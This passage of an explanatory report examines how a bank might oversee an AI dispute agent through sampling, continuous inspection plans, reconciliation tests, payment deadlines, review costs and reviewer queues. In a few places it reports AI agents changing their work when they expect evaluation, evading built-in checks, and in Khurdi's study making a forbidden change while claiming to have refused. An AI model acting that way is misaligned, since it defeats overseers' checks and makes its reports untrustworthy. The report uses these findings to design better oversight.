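Experienced reviewers with good instincts will find faults sooner if they choose what to check, but the faults they find can't support an error rate. In another of OCC's examples, examiners pick 24 of 100 loans and find five in the wrong category. Four of the five come from the two riskiest groups, which contain only four loans in total, so the sample's error rate can't be applied to all 100. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand research that AI has done for them. It would give auditors wide freedom but keep a random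 or stratified portion so that they can follow trends. A bank could split its 40 checks the same way. Twenty random checks a day would find the example's fault in about 15 days on average, wherever it was, and the other 20 could go to refusals, new versions or hunches.

### A sample that grows when errors appear

In 1943 Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan for factories that make items in a continuous stream instead of in batches. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its rules, which translate easily to an agent's cases:

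1. Check every case until i cases in a row are right.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the cases, chosen at random.
3. As soon as one of the checked cases is wrong, go back to checking every case.

Over a long run with a steady error rate p, the average share of cases that reviewers check is

F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that the next i cases are all correct. It is close to 1 when errors are rare, which keeps F close to f, and close to 0 when errors are common, so reviewers check nearly every case. If reviewers notice and correct every error in the cases they check, the share of cases that stay wrong is p × (1 − F). For the dispute agent, the bank might set i at 100 and f at 2%, which is the usual 40 cases a day.

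| True error rate | Share of cases checked | Share left wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 0.95% |
| 3% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 78% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.01% |

When the agent's error rate is at its usual 1%, the plan removes hardly any of the errors. It protects against the agent becoming much worse, by keeping the average error rate after checking to at most about 2.1%, whatever the agent's steady error rate. The fault that spoils 0.5% of cases would barely increase checking, since a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% only moves the share of cases checked from about 5% to 8%. Mayureesawan found in simulations that the formula for F works well for runs of 2,000 items or more, and the dispute agent handles that many in a day.

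A factory inspector can pull a bad item off the line, but a bank that checks every case after execution only finds the damage sooner. The bank would do better to require approval before execution during the full-checking phase. It would then switch often between approval and sampling. At a 1% error rate, with perfect reviewers, the sampling phase lasts about two and a half days on average, followed by full checks of about 173 cases. Hryniewicz considers returning to full checking after a single error the plan's weakest point. In a later version, from 1951, full checking resumes only if a second error turns up soon after the first. Another version adds a check of the next four cases in a row, in case quality has suddenly collapsed.

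Such plans have also been used outside factories. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a related plan that the US Census Bureau was using to control errors in coding and punch-card work. The method has a modern standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling of a Stream*.

The 2.1% limit depends on a steady error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without one the plan still guarantees a limit, but a higher one: (1/f − 1) / (1/f + i), or 33% for these settings. Reaching it would require every case to be right during full checking and wrong during sampling. Critics have compared that to an evil demon trying to outsmart the inspector, and it is unlikely with a machine that stamps out parts. An AI agent could come closer if it could detect when people were checking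 everything, and one agent in Bank-World did change its work because it expected an evaluator. The bank should therefore keep the agent from learning which phase it is in. Girshick also warns that a good long-run average can hide short stretches of very bad work.

### Tests that cover every case

A program can check all 2,000 cases every night at little cost. One common check is reconciliation, which compares two records that should agree. For example, every dispute file marked as paid should match exactly one credit in the ledger, for the same amount and the same customer. That test would find every credit the agent posted twice and every promised credit it never posted. A reviewer who reads 2% of the files and catches 70% of the errors in them would find about 1 in 70 of these errors.

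Like the fixed rules that trigger escalation, the program detects only what someone wrote it to detect. In one task in Khurdi's study, the agent had to stop until a review board approved a change to a computer system. The simulation's built-in checks tested whether the agent had reopened the original incident or moved the change out of its current status. Three of the models together produced 20 harmful runs. In 18 of those, the agent had edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan, and the checks passed all 18.

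Khurdi's own program caught them because it compared the whole database before and after each run and flagged irreversible changes outside what the task allowed. A bank could do something similar by listing what a dispute may change, such as one account balance and one case file, and flagging any other change. This would expose faults that nobody had thought of. A person would still have to read the case file to catch a refusal based on the wrong purchase, because such a refusal changes only the records it should.

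Khurdi's results also support having that person work from the bank's own records. In 12 of 16 runs of the review-board task, Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, made the forbidden change but stated that it had refused. A reviewer who read only that statement would have marked those runs as correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many failures show up in an agent's steps but not in its final output. It recommends automated alerts on unusual steps and having experts regularly read sampled runs.

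Sample review and automated tests work best in sequence. Once a reviewer finds a refusal in which the agent treated a hotel deposit as a final charge, and works out why, a programmer can write a test for that fault and run it on every case since launch. The bank then has a list of affected customers instead of one corrected file. The test also runs every night after that, so reviewers can spend their time on faults that no test covers yet.

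### Customers outside the sample

A bank that relies on sampling knowingly lets some customers come to harm. In the example, 20 wrong decisions take effect each day, and on most days nobody reviews any of them. A customer who wrongly lost $150 could fairly point out that a six-minute review might have prevented the loss.

Approval before execution also lets errors through, as defenders of sampling can point out. With a 70% catch rate, though, it lets through 6 a day instead of 20, so 14 fewer customers are affected. The argument for sampling is much stronger if reviewers are poor. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, approval would still let about 17 errors through each day, after 2,000 reviews.

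Errors that get past approval are also harder to see. Each one has a reviewer's name on it and counts as a checked case in the bank's reports, so the bank may believe it has no errors when it has six a day. To learn the real number, it has to sample the approved cases. Only 0.3% of them are wrong, so reviewers who read 40 a day would notice an error about once every 12 days. They would probably miss many of the same errors their colleagues missed at approval.

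The harm customers suffer under sampling depends largely on what the bank does after it finds a fault. It can review the 76 mishandled disputes and correct most of them, though some customers will have gone without their money for a week or more. A bank that corrects only the sampled file leaves about 75 other customers with the wrong outcome.

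## When do legal deadlines and payment cut-offs leave no time for approval?

Banks can't always choose between approval before execution and a later check, because some payments must arrive before a person could review them. A euro instant payment must arrive within ten seconds, while a dispute review is assumed to take six minutes. US banks have 30 days to answer a complete loan application, which leaves time for a reviewer to spend an afternoon on one. The table lists the main deadlines from shortest to longest.

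| Action | Deadline | If the bank is late | Whether review can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro instant payment | 10 seconds after the bank receives the order | The payer's bank restores the account | No |
| Same-day payment through Fedwire or CHAPS | The system's cut-off that day | The payment goes the next business day | No |
| Returning an unpaid cheque, US | Midnight on the banking day after the bank receives it | The bank owes the full amount | Only in emergencies outside the bank's control |
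| Ordinary transfer, UK and EU | End of the business day after the bank receives the order | The bank owes resulting interest and charges | In the UK, to the fourth business day on reasonable suspicion of fraud |
| Refund of an unauthorised payment, EU | End of the business day after the customer reports it | The customer can sue for the refund | Only if the bank suspects the customer of fraud and tells the authorities |
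| Debit-card error, US | 10 business days after the customer reports it | The bank may owe damages | To 45 or 90 days, if the bank credits the customer provisionally |
| Answer to a credit application, US | 30 days after the application is complete | The bank may owe damages | No |
| Suspicious activity report, US | 30 days after the bank detects the activity | The bank risks penalties | By 30 days, to identify a suspect |

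### Ten seconds for an instant payment

Under European Union rules, the ten seconds start when the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour on any day. That bank must immediately check that the account holds enough money, reserve or debit the amount, and send the payment on. The payee's bank then has to make the money available and confirm it. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must restore the account at once. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send these payments since October 2025, and banks in other EU countries have until July 2027.

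A person can influence such a payment only in advance, for example by writing the rules for an automated check. Customers can also set a limit per payment or per day, and the bank must not execute an order that exceeds it.

Batch sign-off doesn't gain any time either. If an employer submits 300 salaries as one package of instant payments, the time limit for each payment starts when the bank unpacks that payment. But the bank has to start unpacking immediately and finish as soon as possible, so a supervisor can't delay it to check a sample.

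The bank has more time for approval if the customer agrees to a later payment. When a customer arranges on Monday for the rent to go out on Friday at 9 a.m., the ten seconds start on Friday, so a person could review the payment before then. The deadline also doesn't affect work that comes before an order. If an agent prepares payments to the bank's own suppliers, a manager can take days to approve an invoice, because the ten seconds start only when the bank places the order.

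### Same-day cut-offs and returned cheques

Banks send large dollar payments through Fedwire and large sterling payments through CHAPS. In 2025 Fedwire closed to customer payments at 6:45 p.m. Eastern time and CHAPS at 5:40 p.m. in London, and banks often set earlier cut-offs for their own customers. The operators can extend the day for a serious outage, but not for one bank's review backlog. A missed cut-off usually delays the payment until the next business day, which matters little for most invoices but can derail a house purchase. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind US states' payment rules, a bank may also owe interest if it fails to execute a funded order and doesn't tell the customer that day that it has rejected the order.

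The Code is much harsher about cheques. If a $40,000 cheque reaches the bank on Monday and the customer's account holds only $500, the bank has until midnight on Tuesday to return it. If an agent flags the cheque but no reviewer opens the case until Wednesday morning, the bank generally owes the $40,000 itself. The Code excuses delays caused by events such as equipment failure or war if the bank was diligent, but a backlog of reviews is very unlikely to qualify. Returning every doubtful cheque just before midnight is also risky, because a bank that wrongly returns a good cheque can owe its customer damages.

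### Four business days for suspected fraud in the UK

An ordinary transfer in the UK leaves time for review, though not much. The money must reach the payee's bank by the end of the business day after the payer's bank received the order. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay some payments until the end of the fourth business day, to protect customers whom a fraudster has tricked into paying. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions:

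- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order.
- It uses the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the payee's bank, and find out whether it should make the payment.
- By the end of that same business day, it tells the payer about the delay, the reason and any information it needs, unless the law forbids this or it has come to suspect the payer too.

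The rule covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts. Larger business customers can agree with their bank that it won't apply to them.

A bank can't delay a payment just because its review team is busy. The Financial Conduct Authority expects delays to be based on facts rather than speculation, and stresses that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A high anomaly score from an AI agent would therefore justify a closer look within the normal time, but would not by itself justify a four-day delay. The bank would need more specific evidence, such as fraud reports from other customers about the payee's account. If nobody opens the flagged case until the second business day, the bank has lost its right to the longer delay, even if the payment turns out to be suspicious.

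The bank must also pay as soon as it has established that it should, so it can't make a policy of waiting until the fourth day. Even when a delay is justified, the bank has to cover the late fee and interest if the customer was paying a credit card bill, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

### Refund first, investigate later in the EU

EU banks also have until the end of the next business day to complete an ordinary transfer, and no longer than that to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on a ruling of 15 October, describes a customer of a Polish bank who entered her login details on a fake website and lost about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that a bank in this position must refund the customer first and can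 then claim the money back if it proves gross negligence. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority.

A dispute agent at an EU bank would therefore have about a day to credit most customers who report an unauthorised payment, and people could examine the evidence afterwards. Approval before execution would be most useful for refusals, which should be few because the bank must be ready to report its suspicion each time.

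The EU is about to replace its payment law with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, as The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports. Most of the regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, so October 2028 at the earliest.

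The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the version negotiators agreed in the spring, requires the payer's bank to monitor every payment for fraud before executing it. The bank must suspend any payment that it has objectively justified reasons to suspect is fraudulent. If it executes such a payment anyway, the customer bears none of the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. The bank has to prove that it followed the rules.

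Under the text, as under the UK rule, a payment isn't suspicious just because it is unusual, but the text doesn't appear to give banks the UK's extra days. The bank has to try to reach the customer before the end of the next business day. If the customer doesn't answer by then, the bank must decide with the information it has. For an instant payment, it has to decide and announce any refusal within ten seconds, which only software can do. If the software flags the payment as unusual but detects no stronger reason for suspicion, it has to let the payment through.

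### Weeks for disputes, loans and suspicious activity

The invented dispute agent has much more time in the US. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a bank must decide whether an error occurred within ten business days of the customer's report, which can be a phone call. If it needs longer, it can credit the account provisionally and take up to 45 days in total, or 90 for most card purchases. A bank that neither credits the account in time nor investigates in good faith can owe the customer triple damages.

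A reviewer could approve every one of the agent's decisions even within the basic ten days. But Regulation E requires the bank to correct an error within one business day of determining that it occurred. If the agent concludes on Monday that the customer is right, and a reviewer confirms this on Thursday, the customer could argue that the bank was two days late. The bank's procedures and records should therefore show that the agent only proposes a decision and the reviewer makes it.

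The same problem arises with suspicious activity reports, which US banks file when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. The bank has 30 days from detecting the facts that call for a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Under guidance for US bank examiners, an automated alert doesn't start this clock by itself, because someone first has to look into the activity. An alert may be only a score, but an AI agent can investigate the account and write a reasoned draft report. A regulator might then ask why the bank didn't count from the date of the draft. Even with this much time, a bank can file very late, as U.S. Bank did.

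Regulation B gives a bank 30 days after receiving a complete credit application to tell the applicant its decision. The rule excuses a notice made late by a clerical or electronic mistake if the bank has sound procedures to prevent such mistakes. A delay caused by waiting for a reviewer probably wouldn't qualify.

The new EU regulation will add another deadline of this length. If a fraudster posing as the bank tricks a customer into paying, the bank will have 15 business days from receiving the customer's notice and police report to refund the money or explain its refusal in writing, according to The Portugal Brief. The bank must ask for the customer's version of events before it can conclude that the customer was grossly negligent. An agent could gather the records, but three weeks is enough time for a person to read every such case before the bank refuses a refund.

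### A payment that arrives 40 minutes before the cut-off

Suppose a customer of a UK bank orders a £20,000 payment to a builder at 4:20 p.m. on a Tuesday, and the bank's cut-off for same-day payments is 5 p.m. An AI agent takes one minute to check and prepare the payment, which then joins a queue for approval. A review takes six minutes, and the bank then needs five more minutes to screen and send an approved payment.

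| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:20 p.m. | The bank receives the order, and the legal clock starts |
| 4:21 | The payment joins the review queue |
| 4:42 | Last chance to start a review that leaves time to correct a mistake |
| 4:49 | Last chance to start a review that can approve or stop the payment, but not correct it in time |
| 4:55 | Last useful moment to approve the payment for Tuesday |
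| 5:00 | Same-day payments close |
| Wednesday, 4:55 p.m. | Last useful moment to approve the payment within the normal legal limit |
| Monday, 4:55 p.m. | The same, if the bank established grounds to suspect fraud by the end of Wednesday |

The payment can wait in the queue for 28 minutes at most. If there is one reviewer, who is just starting a new case, four cases can go ahead of it. The payment can't wait as long if the agent has made a mistake, because the reviewer needs six minutes to find it, the agent needs one minute to correct it, and the reviewer needs another six to check the correction. The queue should therefore be ordered by deadline, not arrival, so that a payment with nine minutes left is reviewed before a debit-card dispute with nine days left.

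An approval at 4:56 p.m. misses the cut-off, so it is no more useful than one at nine the next morning. But the legal deadline stays the same. The bank received the order before 5 p.m. on Tuesday, so the money must still reach the builder's bank by the end of Wednesday. If the order had arrived at 5:05 p.m., the bank could have treated it as received on Wednesday, and the deadline would have been the end of Thursday.

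### If nobody answers in time

The bank has to decide in advance whether its software will reject, hold or release the payment if no reviewer has opened it by 4:49 p.m.

Rejecting a payment order because nobody has approved it by the cut-off is hard to defend. UK and EU law generally forbid a bank to refuse an order that meets the terms of the customer's contract, unless another law requires a refusal. The bank must also tell the customer why it refused, and a lack of reviewers is a poor reason. Rejection is the right default when the problem is with the order itself, for example when the account doesn't have enough money.

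Holding the payment overnight may break a promise of same-day payment in the customer's contract, but the bank stays within the legal limit as long as the money arrives on Wednesday. If the money arrives later, the bank owes any interest and charges the delay causes, and it is breaking the law unless it has met the conditions for a longer delay. A hold without an end time is the most dangerous default, because the payment can sit in the queue unnoticed for days.

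Releasing the payment meets every deadline, but the bank bears the cost of any mistake the review would have caught. If the agent had changed the account number, the bank would have to refund the customer at once and try to recover the £20,000 itself. If a fraudster had tricked the customer into paying, the bank might have to reimburse the loss under UK rules that took effect in October 2024. The bank should never release a payment by default if doing so would breach sanctions.

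The best default depends on why the payment is waiting. If it is waiting only because it exceeds £10,000, the bank could hold it overnight, put it at the front of Wednesday's queue, and release it at 4:55 p.m. if it has passed all the automated checks. The bank should record that nobody approved it and have someone read the file afterwards. If there are specific signs of fraud, the bank should hold the payment and call the customer on Tuesday evening, since it has only until the end of Wednesday to establish its grounds.

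### Where delay is the bank's own choice

Instant payments need automated checks before execution, and people can only write the rules beforehand and review samples afterwards. The new EU regulation will require such checks for other payments too. Same-day payments and cheque returns leave time for a person to review some cases, but only if the bank orders the queue by deadline and sets a default action for each trigger. In practice, this means sending only exceptions to a person, because a bank that sent every payment for review would miss cut-offs whenever many orders arrived late in the day.

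The law leaves ample time for approval of US debit-card disputes, credit decisions and suspicious activity reports. It usually sets no deadline for work the bank starts itself, such as paying its own suppliers or changing its fraud rules. The ten business days for a debit-card dispute contain 4,800 working minutes, at eight hours a day, and the review is assumed to take six. If a US customer waits eight days for a $150 credit because the file is in a review queue, the delay results from the bank's choices about how many reviewers to employ and which files they review first.

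## What does each arrangement cost, and how long do customers wait?

A bank can shorten the wait for a reviewer by employing more reviewers, but on small disputes the reviewers may cost more than the errors they stop. In the running example, approving every case costs $10,000 a day, while the agent's errors would cause $3,000 of harm a day without any checks.

### The arrangements side by side

The table uses the figures assumed earlier: 2,000 cases a day, 20 of them wrong, $5 a review, $150 of harm per error and a 70% catch rate. Batch sign-off needs further assumptions. The 2,000 cases fill about 6.7 batches of 300. In the cheaper version, a supervisor spends half an hour on each list and notices only the 10% of errors that look odd on a single line. In the other, the supervisor reads 50 random files per batch, corrects any errors in them and releases the rest. The total cost is the cost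 of reviews plus the harm they didn't prevent.

| Arrangement | Review cost a day | Errors stopped | Harm prevented | Total cost | Correct cases that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | 0 | $0 | $3,000 | 0 |
| Approval of every case | $10,000 | 14 | $2,100 | $10,900 | 1,980 |
| Escalation of 200 cases | $1,000 | 8.4 | $1,260 | $2,740 | 188 |
| Batch sign-off, list only | $167 | 2 | $300 | $2,867 | 1,980 |
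| Batch sign-off, 50 files per batch | $1,667 | 2.3 | $350 | $4,317 | 1,980 |
| Sampling of 40 cases | $200 | 0.28, found afterwards | At most $42 | About $3,200 | 0 |

Only escalation and the quick batch sign-off cost less than having no checks. The batch result depends on a guess about how many errors the supervisor notices. If that were fewer than about 6%, batch sign-off would cost more than having no checks.

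Escalation's advantage also depends on flagged cases taking six minutes each, like any others. Triggers tend to pick out difficult cases. If those took 12 minutes each, escalation would cost $2,000 a day and prevent $1,260 of harm. It pays for itself only if a flagged case takes less than about seven and a half minutes.

Sampling looks like poor value in the table because the table leaves out its main benefit, which is finding new faults. Forty reviews a day cost $73,000 a year, as much as the harm from 487 wrong cases. In the earlier example, a fault causes 10 wrong cases a day, and sampling finds it after about 76. If that fault would otherwise have run for eight weeks or more, finding it would pay for the year's sampling.

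### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the case is wrong, d is the catch rate, H is the harm from an error and c is the cost of the review. Dividing by p × d gives the break-even harm, c / (p × d). For the dispute agent this is $5 / (0.01 × 0.7), or about $714. On average, reviewing a case with less than $714 at stake loses money.

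| Chance that the case is wrong | Break-even harm at a 40% catch rate | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $7,143 | $5,556 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $714 | $556 |
| 6%, as among flagged cases | $208 | $119 | $93 |

The same test can be used to decide how many cases to flag. If the bank raises the share it flags from 2% to 5%, each extra error stopped costs about $143 in reviews, slightly less than the $150 of harm it prevents. Going from 5% to 10% costs $179 for each extra error, which is more than the harm prevented. At these figures the bank should flag about 5% of cases, which would save it $340 a day compared with no checks, up from $260 at 2%.

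When reviewers make more mistakes, reaching a given level of reliability also costs more, because people must review more cases. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an agent's cases must go to people to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

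### Deming's rule for inspecting everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed much the same test for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, in which k1 is the cost of inspecting one part and k2 is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It is cheapest to inspect no parts if the share of bad ones is below k1/k2, and to inspect every part if the share is above it.

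In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so the break-even share was 1%. The company tested every circuit, even though only 0.015% were faulty. In another example, a department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even share, so the store was better off checking them all.

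For the dispute agent, a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $150, so the break-even error rate (k1/k2) is 3.3%. Deming's rule assumes that inspectors catch every bad part. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 4.8%. The agent's error rate is 1%, well below that, so under the rule the bank should review nothing. But the rule depends on several conditions that a bank may not meet.

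The factory tests every finished product, so it finds any bad part that got through and pays only for the repair. A bank has no such final test, so if a customer accepts a wrong refusal, the bank pays nothing and the customer never gets the money back.

The bank also has to know the agent's error rate. A rough estimate is enough for $150 disputes, because a month of sampling gave a plausible range of 0.4% to 2.3%, all below the break-even rate of 4.8%. For disputes with $500 at stake, the break-even rate falls to 1.4%, which is inside that range, so the bank can't tell from this estimate which arrangement costs less.

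The rule works less well for systematic errors, because it assumes a steady process. Papadakis, an engineer who tested the rule against factory cases, says it depends critically on the maker monitoring the process continuously and on no batch coming from a period when the process was out of control. If the agent starts to get every hotel deposit wrong, reviewing a hotel claim saves money whenever more than about $7 is at stake, even though the overall error rate has hardly changed. One review can also reveal a fault in hundreds of other files, and the formula doesn't count that benefit. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the process is stable, which is a good argument for sampling.

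The cost of an error is the least reliable number in the calculation. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the rule "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the damage is mostly to the company's reputation, which is hard to put a figure on. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, leaves each organisation to supply its own cost for a missed defect. Some harm shouldn't go into the formula at all. If an agent refuses customers with poor English more often than others, the bank can't use the small sum involved in each refusal, only $150, to justify leaving the fault uncorrected.

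### How a queue forms

Suppose one reviewer gets cases at random times, and reviews vary in length but average six minutes. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

6 minutes / (1 − u)

where u is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's working time that reviews fill.

| Utilisation | Cases an hour | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes |
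| 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 hours |

Raising the reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95% adds 1.5 cases an hour and makes customers wait four times as long. The reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet period to handle cases that arrive later, so at high utilisation a queue takes a long time to clear. Idle time keeps the queue short, but the bank has to pay for it. Including that time, a review costs $6.25 at 80% utilisation, which raises the break-even harm from $714 to $893.

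Cases wait much less with a large team than with an equally busy small one, because any free reviewer can take the next case. If all 2,000 cases arrived during an eight-hour day, approval would take 200 hours, a full day's work for 25 reviewers. With 26 reviewers, a case would wait about five minutes on average for review. With 24, the team would fall behind by 80 cases a day and have a backlog of 1,600 after four weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting reviewers' hours, uses Little's law, a standard result that the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per day. By this calculation, a new case would then wait most of a working day.

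The small team that handles escalated cases is more sensitive to changes in the triggers. With three reviewers and 200 flagged cases a day, each case would wait about eight minutes. If the triggers flagged 11.5% of cases instead of 10%, the wait would be about 44 minutes, and at 12% the queue would grow without limit. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, therefore treats triggers and staffing as one decision. A bank that tightens its triggers after an incident without adding reviewers could create a backlog within days.

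Waiting also depends on how much the work varies from case to case. If every review took exactly six minutes, the two hours at 95% utilisation would fall to 63 minutes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that AI can increase this variation. In its example, a person takes an hour to do a task by hand. With AI, the person spends half an hour on review, but 15% of tasks come back later with errors that take more than two hours to fix. Average human time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet when a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes, because an occasional long repair delays all the tasks behind it. AI shortens the wait only if the team would otherwise be busy more than about three quarters of the time.

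The model also predicts that sensible reviewers will check less as the queue grows, since every minute spent on one case delays all the others. In one calculation, when risky cases became more common, the risk at which a reviewer would check a case rose from about 11% to 33%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real reviewers. If the prediction is right, a 70% catch rate measured on a quiet day will overstate the rate on a busy one.

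*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases have been waiting, approvals per hour and time spent on each case. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Pausing an agent is unpopular, but it is better than letting reviewers approve the backlog without checking it properly.

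### Nights and weekends

An agent works around the clock, whereas reviewers might work from nine to five on weekdays, or 40 of the week's 168 hours. If disputes arrive evenly through the week, about three quarters arrive outside those hours. The average case waits 15 hours for the office to open, even with no queue. A case that arrives just after five on Friday waits 64 hours.

However, cases build up while reviewers are off for the weekend, and more than 5,300 are waiting by nine on Monday. The bank now needs 35 reviewers to keep pace with the week's 14,000 cases. With 40, it would first clear the backlog on Thursday afternoon, and the average wait would be about 26 hours. Weekend shifts would shorten the wait considerably, but probably at a higher hourly wage. Escalation delays only a tenth of customers, although its reviewers work the same hours. Sampled cases can wait until Monday without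 delaying anyone.

### Review times and waits at real banks

Six minutes is short for work that involves judgement. In 2020 the US Treasury's FinCEN estimated that reviewing suspicious transactions takes about 20 minutes per case, and documenting a decision not to report one takes 25 minutes, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). If a dispute review took 20 minutes, it would cost about $17, and the break-even harm would be roughly $2,400.

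Banks say that such work takes far longer. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large US banks, received 15 responses to a survey of its members, which averaged 21.41 hours per suspicious activity report filed. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* gives FinCEN's figure as 1.98 hours. The banks were arguing that the reports are too burdensome, so they had a reason to report high figures. Even so, a tenfold disagreement about a routine task shows how unreliable an assumed review time can be, so a bank should time its own reviewers before it calculates a break-even.

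The UK publishes unusually good figures on how long bank customers wait for decisions. In the first year of the rules on reimbursing people tricked into sending money, payment firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). Customers reported around 269,000 claims, and firms closed 98% within 35 business days, as FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* reports. If the 82% applies to all of those claims, about 48,000 took longer than five business days.

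The share of claims closed within five days had been 84% after nine months, according to PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, so firms may have slowed towards the end of the year. The figures cover the whole life of a claim, including any time spent waiting for information from the customer, so they are an upper limit on the wait caused by a shortage of reviewers.

### Human time left after automation

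Recent studies give a rough idea of how much work stays with people, although most rely on simulations or estimates. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated a conventional fraud-scoring program that may act alone only where recent human audits support it. On three sets of past transactions, the program decided 84%, 67% and 81% of cases automatically. People still reviewed 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, because they also audited some of the automated ones.

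For the online purchases, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% of cases reduced the total share that people reviewed from 27% to 23%, because the extra evidence allowed the program to handle more cases alone. At a 30% audit rate, the total rose to 38% because audits took up most of the reviewers' time. The share also varied by hour. For the European card payments, people had to review every payment in at least one hour out of 20.

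The share of cases left to people can understate the hours they take. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which people keep 20% of cases, but these used to take twice the average time and so made up 40% of the original work. If each now takes 50% longer, perhaps because a reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did, they take 60% of the original hours. Maintaining the system can add more hours. In another hypothetical example, a team handles 100 reviews a month, and automation cuts its total work from 2,400 hours to 994. But the hours for one kind of review, done only five times a month, rise from 120 to 174, including 66 spent supporting the system.

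Estimates suggest large savings but leave out some of the checking. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports that AI agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on audit tasks that auditors expected to take 2 to 12 hours by hand. The auditors' estimates exclude senior review and corrections. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) studied 49 software changes at their own company, Zafin, which sells the system they tested. Staff estimated that it saved 53% of the effort, with people stepping in an average of 2.9 times per change. Nobody timed the same work without AI, so this is weak evidence even for software, and we can infer little from it about disputes.

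### Repairing 20 errors and delaying 1,980 correct cases

Errors that get through also create work. Suppose each one takes an hour of staff time to handle the complaint, correct the account and write to the customer. If the bank found all 20 of the agent's daily errors, repairs would take 20 hours and cost $1,000, a tenth of the cost of approving every case. Adding this $50 to the harm of each error raises the value of approval from $2,100 to $2,800 a day, still far below its $10,000 cost. But the bank pays for repairs only when it finds the errors, so low repair costs may just mean that customers aren't complaining.

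Each day, approval also makes 1,980 customers wait for a decision that was already correct. If the delay costs them more than $1.06 each on average, it does more harm than the $2,100 of errors that approval prevents. A day without $150 probably costs less than that for someone with a comfortable balance, but it could cost much more for someone who misses a rent payment because of it. The bank may also lose customers. If each would have brought in $300 of future profit, the bank loses an average of $1.06 per delayed case when about one in 280 leaves because of the wait.

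The delay mostly hurts customers who are owed money, since someone whose claim the agent rightly refuses loses little by hearing a day later. The bank could therefore post credits at once and require approval only for refusals. With 200 refusals a day, these reviews would cost $1,000 a day and would pay for themselves if at least 4.8% of the refusals were wrong.

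## Why have banks found some automated errors only years later?

In the running example, a daily sample of 40 cases exposes a new fault in the dispute agent after about eight days on average. Some real faults have lasted far longer. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) failed to report large cash deposits for almost three years because its software didn't search for a new transaction code. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, wrongly refused help to mortgage borrowers for about eight years because of a mistake in a formula. Both banks used conventional software, but an AI agent can repeat a mistake just as consistently.

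### CommBank's missing reports

Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. In May 2012 CommBank introduced deposit machines that count cash and credit it to an account immediately. The bank's software searched for two transaction codes to find the deposits the bank had to report, according to the agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

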